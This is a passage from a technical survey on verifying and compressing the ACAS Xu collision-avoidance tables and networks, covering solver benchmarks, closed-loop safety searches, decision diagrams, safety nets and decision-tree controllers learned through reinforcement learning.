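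A tool that solves everything therefore takes at most six hours, whereas Reluplex took ten days for fewer checks. Some of that gain comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor. The totals are also consistent with the 2017 verdicts. Reluplex proved 130 cases and refuted 36, leaving 20 that it did not finish or that its developers left out, and the newer tools' totals are higher by 9 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Not every counterexample is a fault, because the competition checks properties 3 and 4 on three networks that were originally excluded. Those networks cover at least 60 seconds until vertical separation is lost, and they were presumably excluded because giving no alert about an intruder dead ahead is reasonable with that much time left.

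Even a simple tool can now settle about half of the ACAS Xu benchmark. SuperSimple, which its developer kept deliberately minimal, searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without any splitting, and it settled 92 of the 186 checks. Verification can still be hard for other networks. On 60 checks of image classifiers, which their proposer chose to span a range of difficulty, the best tool settled 38. ACAS Xu networks have only 5 inputs and 13,000 weights, and a safety-critical rule with many more inputs would take more computation to verify.

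### Rounding the inputs

Christensen and colleagues avoided the solver by rounding every input to a fixed grid before it reached the network, then running the network on every grid point. Bak and Tran, who build on an earlier proposal of this kind, point out that this method works for networks of any size and with any type of layer, because it only requires running them.

The five ACAS Xu tables have about 449 million states. Boniol and colleagues measured 1.6 microseconds for one run of a network on a desktop computer, so running the networks on every state would take about 12 minutes.

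Rounding the network's inputs causes some loss of performance, which Bak and Tran say is usually small. The rounded network's answers jump at the edges of cells, as a table's do, so it loses the smoothness that made the network attractive. It is in effect a table whose entries the software computes as needed, so it still saves memory. It also shares the nearest-neighbour table's weakness when the software adds up weighted scores for several possible states. The number of grid points multiplies with every added input, so the method suits little besides small control problems.

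### Searching backwards from a collision

None of the ten properties covers a whole encounter, so Bak and Tran combined rounding with a backward search. It relies on the ideal assumptions mentioned earlier (perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder that flies straight) and has five steps:

1. Divide all possible near mid-air collisions into boxes. Only relative position matters, so the intruder always sits at the origin and flies east. Boxes 500 feet wide, with steps of 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading, give 1,267,200 cases, counting the five possible last advisories and whether the aircraft are level or closing vertically.
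2. For each box, compute where the aircraft were one second earlier. At a fixed turn rate the equations of motion are linear, so this set is exact.
3. Round the earlier states to the grid and run each of the five networks that could have been active. Throw away every state in which the network does not give the advisory that step 2 assumed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If no states are left, nothing leads to that collision. If a remaining state has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, the search has found a complete path from a legitimate start to a collision.
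5. Replay that path on the original networks, without rounding. If they avoid the collision, halve the width of the grid and search again.

The first search found a collision within a minute, and the aircraft also collided when the encounter was replayed with the original networks. Besides the encounter in which the ownship turns back into the intruder's path, the search found one that lasts 159 seconds, with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before that collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. At that moment the direction to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees, so one of the network's inputs jumps from one end of its range to the other, although the aircraft have barely moved relative to each other. Bak and Tran consider this a strong candidate for the root cause. If so, compression probably contributed, because in the table the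 two ends describe the same physical situation and dynamic programming should give them the same scores.

The researchers then looked for a range of conditions in which the system is safe. When they limited the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid, every path died out, which proved the system safe in that range. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. Since 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, the guarantee excludes most of the aircraft that would carry the system.

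Because the analysis assumes ideal conditions, such as perfect sensors and a cooperative intruder, the collisions it finds are more convincing, but a system that passes may still fail when the pilot is slow or the intruder turns. The guarantee also covers only the rounded system, and only collisions that occur at the one-second checks. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 1,000 feet per second each cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger circle in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. The search would probably catch a slightly shifted version of the same encounter, because it covers all starting positions, but the proof does not establish this. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

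### Bounding every possible encounter

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) works forwards instead. The method divides the possible states into cells and uses network verification tools to bound the network's outputs in each cell, which shows which advisories it could give there. It then computes everywhere the aircraft could go under any of those advisories. The result includes every encounter that could happen and some that could not. If it contains no near mid-air collision, the system is safe as long as the aircraft move within the assumed limits, but any collision it does contain may be one of the impossible encounters.

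Because ACAS Xu was not public, researchers built two open systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. VerticalCAS, which advises climbs and descents, has a table of 36.4 million states. Nine networks replace the table, cutting storage from 1.22 GB to 103 KB, and match its advice 94.9 per cent of the time. HorizontalCAS advises turns, using 40 networks with five layers of 25 units. HorizontalCAS is much simpler than ACAS Xu because the ownship always flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, which leaves three inputs per network.

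The method can include factors that Bak and Tran left out. In HorizontalCAS, a weak turn means any rate between 1 and 2 degrees per second, and the intruder may turn at up to 1 degree per second in either direction. Julian and Kochenderfer also added pilot delay and sensor error. They proved both systems safe, then relaxed the limits on the aircraft's movements until the proofs failed. When a network was unsafe, they could repair it by adjusting its scores in flight or by lowering the penalty for alerts when computing the table.

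In Bak and Tran's comparison, the forward analysis of HorizontalCAS took 227 processor-hours and used 74 million cells. At the same two speeds, the backward search proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds on 128 virtual processors. That is about two processor-hours, so the saving is about a factor of 100, smaller than the raw times suggest. The forward method covers the networks as they are, with uncertain turns and a manoeuvring intruder, whereas the backward search covers a rounded version under ideal conditions.

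### The same question for a table

Tables need closed-loop proofs too. The vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², so it stops from speed v within v²/16 metres, and a state is recoverable if the distance is greater than that. The table is safe only if "carry on" never turns a recoverable state into an unrecoverable one before the next decision.

At 41 m and 21 m/s the vehicle needs 27.6 m to stop, so the state is recoverable. The nearest grid point, 50 m and 25 m/s, has a score of −1, so the vehicle carries on. One second later the obstacle is 20 m away and the vehicle still needs 27.6 m to stop. The table causes a crash even though it satisfies its single-decision property.

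Jeannin and colleagues compared the airliner table with the situations they had proved safe and found states in which the table's advisory conflicted with the proof. Such a conflict is a warning but may not lead to a collision, because a later advisory may still correct the first. The hard part is the proof about the aircraft's motion, which engineers need whatever form the decision rule takes.

Only the comparison depends on whether the advisories come from a table or a network. A table needs one check per cell, and a network needs a solver or rounded inputs. *Reluplex* suggests combining the two lines of work, so that a solver checks whether a network's advisories lead to collision avoidance. Julian and Kochenderfer mention an earlier study that derived such network properties from the equations of motion. The backward search also applies directly to tables, because its third step only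 needs an advisory for each rounded state, which a table can supply as well as a network can.

### Costs that solver times leave out

First, the proofs have to be repeated. When a property fails, engineers usually retrain the network, which changes thousands of weights at once. This voids every earlier proof, and the new network may break a property that the old one satisfied. With a six-hour limit on the full set of ACAS Xu checks, an engineer can retrain and recheck every night. At 227 processor-hours for a simplified closed-loop system, the engineer has to decide whether each round is worth running. A regenerated table also needs rechecking, but if only some entries changed, only those have to be rechecked for the single-decision properties.

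Rounding is another problem, because both the deployed network and the solver round their calculations. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations when the error passed a millionth, which its developers say increases confidence without guaranteeing a correct answer. Earlier editions of the competition for verification tools accepted counterexamples that fell outside the stated region by a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly in the region. They still allow errors of up to 0.0001 in the output, but a counterexample that relies on this allowance no longer overturns another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that verdicts very close to a boundary can still depend on the numerical details of how the network runs.

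The solver can also have bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT returned 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, nnenum returned 58, α,β-CROWN returned one, and PyRAT and Vibecheck returned none. Running the network on a counterexample shows whether it is valid, but a wrong proof is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample, so the organisers eventually want to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Checkable proofs matter more as solvers become quicker to write. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and a certification authority would have to decide how far to trust a tool like that, whatever its record.

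Finally, the solver checks a file that describes the network, but the aircraft runs compiled code. That code selects one of 45 networks, scales the inputs, adds up the scores for several possible states, and applies penalties and online costs before picking an advisory. A proof about the network's scores does not cover these steps. The table version has most of the same surrounding code, which needs its own proof there too. But a table lookup only copies stored numbers, while a network performs about 13,000 multiplications and additions, and the order in which the processor does them can change the last digits of the result. An engineer can allow for this by proving each property with a margin larger than the possible rounding error, or by enumerating a rounded network with the same processor and code that will fly.

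## Shrinking the table while keeping every decision

Two methods can shrink an ACAS Xu table without changing any of its decisions. A decision diagram is a graph of yes/no tests that returns the table's winning advisory for every grid state. A safety net is a small table of corrections that overrides a neural network wherever the network's advisory differs from that of the table it learned to imitate. Decision diagrams have shrunk the five full ACAS Xu tables from 4.7 GB to about 12 MB. Researchers have published detailed sizes for safety nets only on reduced versions of the system, where the savings are smaller than they look.

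### Merging the repeated parts of a table

The 16-cell braking table from the first section follows a simple pattern. If its four distances and four speeds are each numbered 0 to 3, the entry is "brake" exactly when the speed number is higher than the distance number. A program can check this by writing each number as two binary digits and comparing the first digits. If they differ, the car brakes if the speed has the 1 and carries on if the distance has it. If they are equal, the program compares the second digits, and the car brakes only if the speed has a 1 and the distance a 0.

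The first digits can be equal in two ways, both 0 or both 1. A decision tree needs a separate copy of the second comparison for each case, which brings it to seven tests in total. A decision diagram stores that comparison once and points to it from both places, so it needs only five. The order of the tests also affects the size, and a diagram that tests both distance digits before any speed digit needs seven tests for the same table.

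Once the order of the inputs is fixed, each function has exactly one fully merged diagram. An engineer can therefore check whether two versions of a table make the same decisions by building both diagrams and comparing them.

### Building the diagrams for ACAS Xu

Boniol and colleagues built one diagram for each of the five ACAS Xu tables, in these steps:

1. Write the position of each of the six variables on its grid in binary. Four digits are enough for τ and for each speed, and six for the distance and each angle, which makes 30 digits per state.
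2. Use Gray code, a way of numbering in which neighbouring values always differ in a single digit.
3. For each advisory, collect all the states where it wins and merge them into one diagram, which answers "yes" for those states and "no" for the rest.
4. Let the software library search for a better order of the 30 digits.
5. Check that no state belongs to two advisories and that every state belongs to one.
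6. Drop the largest of the five diagrams, because its advisory is the answer whenever the other four say no. Join the remaining four under two extra digits that select which one to read, and generate C code from the result.

Gray code helps when an advisory covers a band of neighbouring values. In ordinary binary, the middle two of four values are 01 and 10, so a program has to read both digits to recognise them. In Gray code they are 01 and 11, so the second digit is enough. But with the same order of tests, the braking diagram grows from five tests to seven in Gray code, because the rule compares two numbers with each other. Boniol and colleagues justify using Gray code by the geometry of the advisories and give no size for ordinary binary.

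For the table whose previous advisory is a strong right turn, reordering the tests cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes (a node is one test) to 483,638. The improved order puts the leading digits of the distance, angles and speeds first and all four digits of τ last. Boniol and colleagues conclude that τ has little influence on the advisory, and that splitting the neural networks by τ may have been a poor choice. The order is only weak evidence for this, because it reflects which tests the diagram can share, not how often a change in τ changes the advisory.

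The check in step 5 that every state belongs to one advisory can cover only patterns that correspond to a state. Thirty binary digits allow about 1.07 billion patterns, and only 90 million of them, or 8.4 per cent, do. The rest get whichever advisory was dropped in step 6, which for the strong-right table is a weak left turn. If a bug produced an invalid pattern in flight, the aircraft would turn left without any warning, unless the surrounding code rejected such patterns.

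The generated program has about 1.5 million lines, so nobody will check it by reading. Boniol and colleagues instead ran it on every entry of the tables and found that it always returned the table's advisory. This proves that the program matches the tables on the machine they used, without relying on the library that built the diagrams. Repeating the check on flight hardware would be quick, since all 449 million states would take about 55 minutes at the average speed they measured on their slowest board.

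### Memory and speed

The five lookup tables take 944 MB each, and the diagrams take 2.7, 1.8, 1.8, 2.8 and 2.8 MB. The total drops from 4,720 MB to 11.9 MB, by a factor of about 400.

Most of that saving comes from leaving out the scores. A table uses about ten bytes per state, enough for five two-byte scores. The winning advisory alone needs three bits, so a plain list of advisories for one table would take about 34 MB, 28 times less than the table. Merging repeated parts then makes the list another 12 to 19 times smaller. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that the raw comparison is unfair and offer 94 MB per table as a fairer figure, which still favors the diagrams.

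They timed the diagram for the strong-right table, one of the two largest, on ten million random states and compared it with the networks. The table below gives average times in microseconds, with the slowest single run in brackets.

| Platform | Network | Decision diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 1.6 (3,010) | 0.45 (2,640) |
| BeagleBone Green board | 514 (16,358) | 7.4 (5,786) |
| BeagleBone X15 board | 72 (5,267) | 2.9 (1,064) |
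| RISC-V board | 279 (4,574) | 5.4 (404) |
| Kria KR260 board | 199 (1,400) | 3.1 (188) |
| ZCU102 programmable chip | not reported | 1.4 (2.2) |

The original tables didn't fit on any of the embedded boards. Operating system interruptions probably contributed as much as the code itself to the slowest run times, because one diagram evaluation reads at most a few dozen digits for each of four advisories. On the programmable chip, which ran no operating system, the slowest evaluation took less than twice as long as the fastest.

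Since ACAS Xu decides once per second, all of these times are short enough for one intruder with a known state. Memory is a tighter limit on the programmable chip. A single diagram used more than 70 per cent of the chip's 4 MB, so all five would need external memory or a larger chip.

### What the diagrams lose with the scores

When ACAS Xu faces several intruders, it combines the costs of each advisory across all of them. Suppose a left turn, "clear of conflict" and a right turn cost 8, 3 and 1 for one intruder, and 1, 3 and 8 for another. The best advisory is a right turn for the first intruder alone and a left turn for the second alone. The summed costs are 9, 6 and 9, so the best advisory for both is "clear of conflict", which means flying straight on between them. The diagrams return only "right" and "left", which isn't enough information to work out that answer.

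Boniol and colleagues therefore limit their method to encounters with one intruder. Even then, the weighted sums over several possible states and the online costs require scores. The diagrams reproduce only what the table returns for one exactly known state, before these adjustments.

Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the scores in the diagram as well would take about 15 more binary digits, and they expect the diagram to grow substantially. Merging works because neighbouring states usually share an advisory, but they rarely share a score. Even the small braking table has seven different scores for its two possible decisions. It might help to handle the large regions where the advisory is obviously "clear of conflict" separately and let the diagram return any value there, allowing more merging. Boniol and colleagues leave this to future work.

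### Testing the 2017 properties on the tables

Diagrams make single-decision properties easy to check. In the braking table, the near-and-fast region covers distance numbers 0 and 1 and speed numbers 2 and 3. All four cells have a first distance digit of 0 and a first speed digit of 1. For those digits the diagram gives "brake" without testing any others, so two tests prove that the decision is "brake" in the whole region.

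In general, one diagram describes the states that the property covers, another describes the states where the table's advisory breaks the requirement, and the software computes their overlap. If the overlap is empty, the property holds. Otherwise, any state in it is a counterexample. The time this takes depends on the number of nodes in the diagrams, which is far smaller than the number of states.

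Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties from *Reluplex* this way on all five tables, and four of the properties failed on at least one table.

| Property | Result for the networks in 2017 | Tables on which it fails, by previous advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | held for 41 of 45, 4 timed out | clear, strong left, strong right |
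| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | failed for 35 of 36 | clear, strong left, strong right |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | held for the one network tested | weak right, strong right |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timed out on the one network tested | weak left, weak right |

Boniol and colleagues see a discrepancy between the properties verified on networks and the behaviour of the real tables, but the 2017 study never verified property 7 and had already refuted property 2. It applied properties 5 and 7 to one network each, both for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict", and the table for that advisory satisfies both properties. Property 5 fails only on the two tables for an aircraft already turning right, where there may be good reason to advise something other than a strong right turn.

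Property 1 concerns the size of a score, and property 2 concerns the ranking of the scores. The diagrams store neither the sizes nor the rankings, so Boniol and colleagues must have restated both properties in terms of the winning advisory, but they don't give the new wording. The natural candidate is "the advisory is clear of conflict", which would explain why the two properties, which cover the same situation, fail on the same three tables.

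If that is what they checked, a failure shows little about the original properties. Suppose the costs are 20 for "clear of conflict", 15 for a weak left turn and 30 for the rest. The restated property fails because the weak left turn has the lowest cost. But "clear of conflict" is still not the worst advisory, so the original property 2 holds, and 20 may be well below the limit in property 1. Boniol and colleagues report that every counterexample was a genuine violation in the table, but they don't say whether they checked the scores or only the winning advisory. The tables contain the scores, so searching them directly would show whether they satisfy the original properties.

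A success is more informative for property 2, because if "clear of conflict" is the chosen advisory in every state the property covers, it can't be the worst one in any of them. On this reading, the tables for the two weak turns satisfy property 2 as originally written, while at least 17 of the 18 networks for the same previous advisories violate it. The newer tables therefore don't share the networks' tendency to repeat the previous advisory after a weak turn, so that tendency may have come from the compression or from the older tables.

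Property 8 had failed on one network because that network disagreed with its table. The property holds on the matching new table, as expected from the 2017 explanation.

A verdict of "holds" also needs a check that the property covered some states. Property 3 concerns distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. If none of the 41 grid distances lies in that range, the property holds whatever the table contains. Counting the covered states would reveal this, and the count is quick to compute from a diagram. Boniol and colleagues added an eleventh property, which requires "clear of conflict" when a slower intruder is directly behind. It holds on all five tables, but it allows the intruder's direction to vary by only 0.6 degrees and its heading by 7. If the grid's 39 angles are evenly spaced, they are about 9.5 degrees apart, so the check involves at most one direction and one heading.

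Boniol and colleagues give this last property as an example of what diagrams make possible, because it compares the two speeds, while checks of networks usually set a separate range for each input. The advantage is smaller than they suggest, because solvers based on the simplex method, such as Reluplex, directly accept linear inequalities like "the intruder is no faster than the ownship". Diagrams have a clearer advantage with non-linear conditions, because the software can evaluate any condition on a finite set of states.

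### How a safety net corrects a network

A safety net lets a network be wrong at some points and stores the table's answers for them. For example, the two-unit braking network from the first section disagrees with the braking table at four of the 16 grid points: 10 m and 5 m/s, 30 m and 15 m/s, 50 m and 25 m/s, and 70 m and 35 m/s. At each point the table's score is −1, which narrowly gives "carry on", while the network's output is 5, which gives "brake". A safety net for this network would store these four points with the answer "carry on".

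While the vehicle is moving, the software rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point and searches the stored corrections for it. If the point is there, the software uses the stored answer; otherwise, it runs the network. The search has to come first because the network's output doesn't show whether it is wrong.

Damour and colleagues proposed this design for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. In the box-by-box check described earlier, they accepted any network advisory that the table gives at a corner of the box. DeepPoly, an approximate tool, checked all the boxes in about 15 minutes and settled those where one advisory clearly wins. The exact solvers Reluplex and Planet worked on the rest for another 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network. Most of the difficult boxes were in regions where the system advises a turn. Boxes that failed the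 check went into the safety net.

Covering the whole range of speeds at τ = 0 would take 36.8 million boxes, 121 times the 304,000 needed for one pair of speeds. If the share of difficult boxes stayed the same, the solvers would take eight to ten months on the same equipment.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) used a less demanding method. *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues, 2024), by DLR researchers, describes a safety net as a sparse table that holds only the points where the neural networks fail. In the August 2026 study, Christensen and colleagues built such nets for HorizontalCAS (HCAS) and VerticalCAS (VCAS) by running the networks on every grid point and storing the errors.

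### Grid points and whole boxes

These two approaches guarantee different things. Checking the grid points shows that the system matches the table at those points and nothing about the states in between. A network can be right at 30 m and at 50 m and wrong at 40 m, because three ReLU units are enough to produce a spike between 38 and 42 m that is zero everywhere else:

max(0, d − 38) − 2 × max(0, d − 40) + max(0, d − 42),

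where d is the distance. The guarantee therefore depends on rounding every measured state before the network sees it.

The box check covers every real-valued state, so the network can receive raw measurements, but the check is lenient near the boundaries between advisories. If a box has "clear of conflict" at one corner and "strong right" at another, the network may give either advisory anywhere in the box, even "clear of conflict" right next to the "strong right" corner. Damour and colleagues report that 87 per cent of their boxes have the same advisory at every corner. The network must match the table exactly in those boxes, and may give any of the corner advisories in the other 13 per cent.

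Neither method reproduces the advice of a system that interpolates between table entries, as the airliner version of ACAS X does. A safety net or decision diagram that rounds to one grid point would give different advice in some states between the points, even if it matched the table at every point.

### When a safety net saves memory

The size of a safety-net system is

network size + error rate × number of states × bytes per correction.

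Christensen and colleagues report the following results, with sizes converted to millions of bytes:

| | Horizontal (HCAS) | Vertical (VCAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid states | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks | 40, total 3.4 MB | 9, total 1.5 MB |
| States where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections | 1.6 MB | 232 MB |
| Total | 5.0 MB | 234 MB |
| Reduction against a 4 GiB table | about 860 times | about 18 times |

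The reductions of "almost three orders of magnitude" and "slightly more than one" are relative to the memory that the full ACAS X needs, but these small open systems have much smaller tables. The safety net also returns only the winning advisory, not the scores, so the fair comparison is with a plain list of advisories at one byte per state. That list takes 2.2 MB for the horizontal system and 36.5 MB for the vertical one, and the safety nets are about two and six times as large, respectively.

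The formula shows why. A safety net beats the plain list only if

error rate < (1 − network bytes per state) / bytes per correction.

For the vertical system, the networks take 0.04 bytes per state, and each correction takes about 280 bytes because of the search structure that holds it. The safety net would save space only if the error rate were below 0.34 per cent, and it is 2.2 per cent. Christensen and colleagues point out that a plain binary format would need only 17 bytes per correction. That raises the limit to 5.6 per cent, so the safety net would save space, at about 15 MB by the formula or 20 MiB by their own estimate. However, an advisory in the vertical system fits into four bits, so a tightly packed list would take only 18 MB. Clearly improving on that list would require smaller corrections. For example, packing a grid index and an advisory into four bytes would bring the total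 to about 5 MB.

No format helps for the horizontal system. Its networks take 1.6 bytes per state and the plain list takes one, so the networks would be larger even if they made no errors.

The best network size also depends on how much memory each correction takes, since each weight takes four bytes. If a correction takes 280 bytes, removing one error offsets the memory of 70 extra weights, but if it takes four bytes, removing one error offsets only one. In the DLR study, networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units did best. Larger networks varied more from one training run to the next and did not need fewer corrections on average.

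Training small networks on the winner alone, rather than on the scores, cut the median number of corrections by at least a factor of ten. Damour and colleagues, by contrast, had found that networks trained on scores agreed with the table more often. Christensen and colleagues attribute the difference to the network shapes, since the earlier study tried winner-only training on just one wide network. A network that learns only the winner can't handle several intruders, because that requires adding up scores. Networks trained on scores only partly solve this problem. The safety net guarantees the winner for each single state, but the network's other scores are still approximations, so a sum over several intruders can differ from the table's.

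The study reports that the median share of corrections was ten to a hundred times lower in the vertical system than in the horizontal one, yet the average error of the final vertical networks is six times higher. A few poorly trained networks among the nine may explain this, and retraining them could shrink the safety net considerably.

### Conflicting sizes for the earlier safety nets

The two 2026 papers disagree on how much memory the earlier safety nets took. Christensen and colleagues report that the 2021 design takes 122 to 218 MB, almost all of it for network weights. Boniol and colleagues report 0.5 MB of networks per table, but at least 65 MB with the safety net.

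Given the layer sizes in the 2021 paper, the first figure, 122 MB, can't be the size of the networks. The paper's regular design has six hidden layers of 50 units, which makes 13,305 weights, or 53 kB at four bytes each. Forty-five such networks take 2.4 MB, and 122 MB would hold about 2,300. *Reluplex* gives under 3 MB for the same array. Pagetti (2023), who co-wrote the 2021 paper, also gives 3 MB in a slide presentation, against 4 GB for the tables. The confusion may have started with the 2021 paper, whose introduction reports that the 45 networks reduced the size from 4 GB to 150 MB.

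The reported sizes of the 2021 corrections also vary, from about 4 kB for the best networks to 974 kB for networks of the original kind, so the 2021 system was a few megabytes in total for a problem with τ and both speeds fixed. The 65 MB comes from a 2023 doctoral thesis by another co-author, Arthur Clavière, and is compatible with the smaller size because it applies to a much larger problem, with only one of the table's inputs fixed. The 162 kB that Christensen and colleagues quote for one of the 2021 designs would grow to about 33 MB if failures were equally common at all 121 combinations of speeds and each box stored limits for five inputs instead of three.

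### The full ACAS Xu tables in each form

Christensen and colleagues warn that their open systems, HCAS and VCAS, are far smaller than the real ones. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds, while the standard covers 0 to 600 knots, and it covers distances up to 56,000 feet instead of about 85,000. VCAS limits climbs and descents to 6,000 feet per minute, against a design maximum of 10,000. The researchers estimate that one part of the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states, some 22,000 times as many as one part of HCAS. One part of the full airliner version would have about 130 million, some 32 times as many as one part of VCAS.

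The ACAS Xu estimate assumes a grid as fine as the one in the open system. The tables that Boniol and colleagues compressed have about 9 million states for each previous advisory and value of τ, 167 times as many as HCAS. A safety net for these tables would still be larger than the published ones, but by a factor closer to 100 than to 10,000.

The table below compares the forms for all five tables. The sizes for the plain list and the safety net are calculations. Those for the safety net assume an error rate of 2 per cent, as in the 2018 study, and four bytes per correction.

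| Form | Size | Table's advisory at every grid state | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables | 4,720 MB | yes | exact |
| List of advisories, three bits each | 168 MB | yes | none |
| Decision diagrams | 11.9 MB | yes | none |
| 45 networks | 2.4 MB | no | approximate |
| 45 networks with a safety net | about 38 MB | yes | approximate |

Single decision trees can't compete with these forms, since in the 2018 study they made more errors than a network even at 100 MB.

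A safety net with networks of this size would need an error rate below 0.53 per cent to take less memory than the diagrams. The publicly available networks have a much higher error rate on the new tables, where they miss many of the turn advisories. Larger networks trained on the new tables might get below 0.53 per cent, since HCAS reached 0.35 per cent, but HCAS had fixed speeds and many more weights per state. On current evidence, the diagrams are the better choice unless the aircraft can use the network's approximate scores, which could justify the safety net's extra memory.

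### When the reference table is wrong

Both methods treat the table as the definition of correct behaviour. Christensen and colleagues base a certification argument for the safety net on this. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to show how well a model generalises to inputs it has not seen, and the statistical bounds for neural networks are usually too loose to be useful. If the network has run on every input it can receive, and the safety net corrects every error, there are no unseen inputs left. Even a poor network then meets the requirement, but the system needs more memory.

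The argument depends on the table being right, as the earlier braking example shows. At 41 m and 21 m/s, following the table means carrying on until it is too late to stop, whereas the two-unit network brakes at the nearest grid point. A safety net classes the network's answer as an error and replaces it with "carry on". The corrected system then agrees with the table everywhere and hits the obstacle that the network alone would have avoided.

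A solver may also prove that a network has a property its table violates. With its safety net, the network matches the table at every grid point, so the corrected system violates the property too. Proofs about the network alone therefore don't establish properties of the corrected system, which has to be judged by the table's properties.

Damour and colleagues accept the table as the requirement because it is part of a standard that the authorities have recognised. In their certification argument, they acknowledge that standardised data may not be enough, and respond with simulations that compare the new system with the real tables in many encounters. These simulations can reveal faults in the compression but not errors that both systems share. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the higher-level requirements should count as the truth.

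A failed property doesn't settle that question, since the property may be too strict, as *Reluplex* concluded about property 2. An engineer can take the counterexample state, look up its five scores in the original table on the ground, and see how far the winning advisory is ahead of the one the property requires. If the margin is tiny, changing the advisory there would do little harm. If it is large, the engineer needs to simulate the encounter with each advisory to find out whether the table's choice avoids a collision that the required one would cause.

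If the table is wrong, its designers have to change the costs or the aircraft model, recompute the table and rebuild the diagrams from it. With a safety net, the engineer can keep the old network, run it on every grid state and store a new list of its differences from the table. That would take minutes on a desktop computer, whereas training took 77 hours for HCAS and 269 for VCAS. The list would grow with every change to the table, until the memory saved by retraining the network justified the time it took.

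## Single decision trees as controllers

A single decision tree was a poor replacement for the ACAS Xu table, but trees do much better on smaller control problems. A tree with three nodes (a node is a test or a leaf) can balance a pole on a moving cart, and one with 769 can win every round of Pong.

Most of these trees come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts its decision rule, called a policy, to collect more reward. The total reward in one run is called the return. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 17 works up to 2024 that copy a trained policy into a tree and 10 that train a tree directly.

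### Copying a network with VIPER

The obvious way to copy a network is to record what it does and fit a tree to the recordings. The trouble starts when the tree makes a small mistake. It drifts into states that the network never visited, where the recordings contain no examples to learn from. VIPER, the method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, therefore lets the tree do the driving and the network do the correcting:

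1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Look up which action the network would take in each of these states, and add the answers to the data from all earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from the data, choosing states in proportion to a weight.
4. Fit a new tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly picks the threshold that best separates the actions.
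5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

The weight of a state s is

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the return the network expects from s onwards, and the minimum is what it expects after the worst possible action a. For the braking vehicle, suppose a crash costs 100 and braking a second too early costs 1. At 30 m and 20 m/s the vehicle can still stop, but after one more second it can't, so the state has a weight of about 100. At 80 m and 10 m/s either action is nearly harmless and the weight is about 1. The tree then spends its splits where a mistake is expensive.

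Bastani and colleagues built an extreme example of what goes wrong without the weights. The states lie in a row. The best plan is to go left many times and then turn down at one particular state, and a slightly smaller reward waits at the right-hand end. Counting disagreements would favor a policy that always goes left, which differs from the best plan only at the turning but earns nothing, over one that always goes right, which differs almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward.

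In Pong, the weighted method needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while the unweighted one needed 7,967. The controller received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, not the screen image. The weight is only a rough measure when there are more than two actions, because it depends on the worst action and not on the one the tree takes. Bastani and colleagues prove a mathematical guarantee for the weighted method, but it doesn't strictly cover trees because it assumes a kind of training that tree fitting doesn't satisfy.

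### Searching for the best small tree

Search can find a small enough tree without using a neural network. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) runs every tree up to a chosen size in a simulator and keeps the one that reaches the goal in the fewest steps. The simulator can be a black box, as long as it is deterministic.

Thresholds have to come from a fixed list, or there would be infinitely many trees. With P possible tests, n test nodes and A actions, a tree of a given shape has up to P^n × A^(n+1) versions. The cart-pole system has four state variables, so 20 thresholds for each give 80 possible tests. With two actions, a given shape has up to about 8 million versions if it has three test nodes and 34 trillion if it has six.

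The search skips most possible trees by using what happened in the runs it has already simulated. For example, if the first tree tests "is x at least 1?" and the smallest x that got a yes during the run was 2.3, raising the threshold to 2 would change none of the answers. The run would be identical, so the search can skip to 3. For trees of depth two, this cut the number of simulated trees from 2.2 million to 49,000 for the cart and pole, and from 845,000 to 126,000 for a swinging pendulum.

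The exponential growth remains. For pendulum trees of depth three, going from 5 to 20 thresholds per variable raised the average search time from 7 seconds to 6 minutes. But adding thresholds sometimes shortens the search. The cart-and-pole search took 24 minutes with 10 thresholds per variable and 10 seconds with 15, because the search with 15 soon found a tree that balanced the pole for the maximum of 10,000 steps and could stop.

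The result is the best tree only for the listed thresholds and starting states. It might fail from any other starting state, so the search doesn't replace a proof. But the search can show that no tree of a given size works from the listed starting states, which neither copying nor training can do.

### Training a tree by gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the result would change if each weight changed slightly and adjusts the weights accordingly. This fails for an ordinary tree. At a distance of 40 m, moving a threshold from 45 m to 44.9 m doesn't change the tree's output, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to move the threshold.

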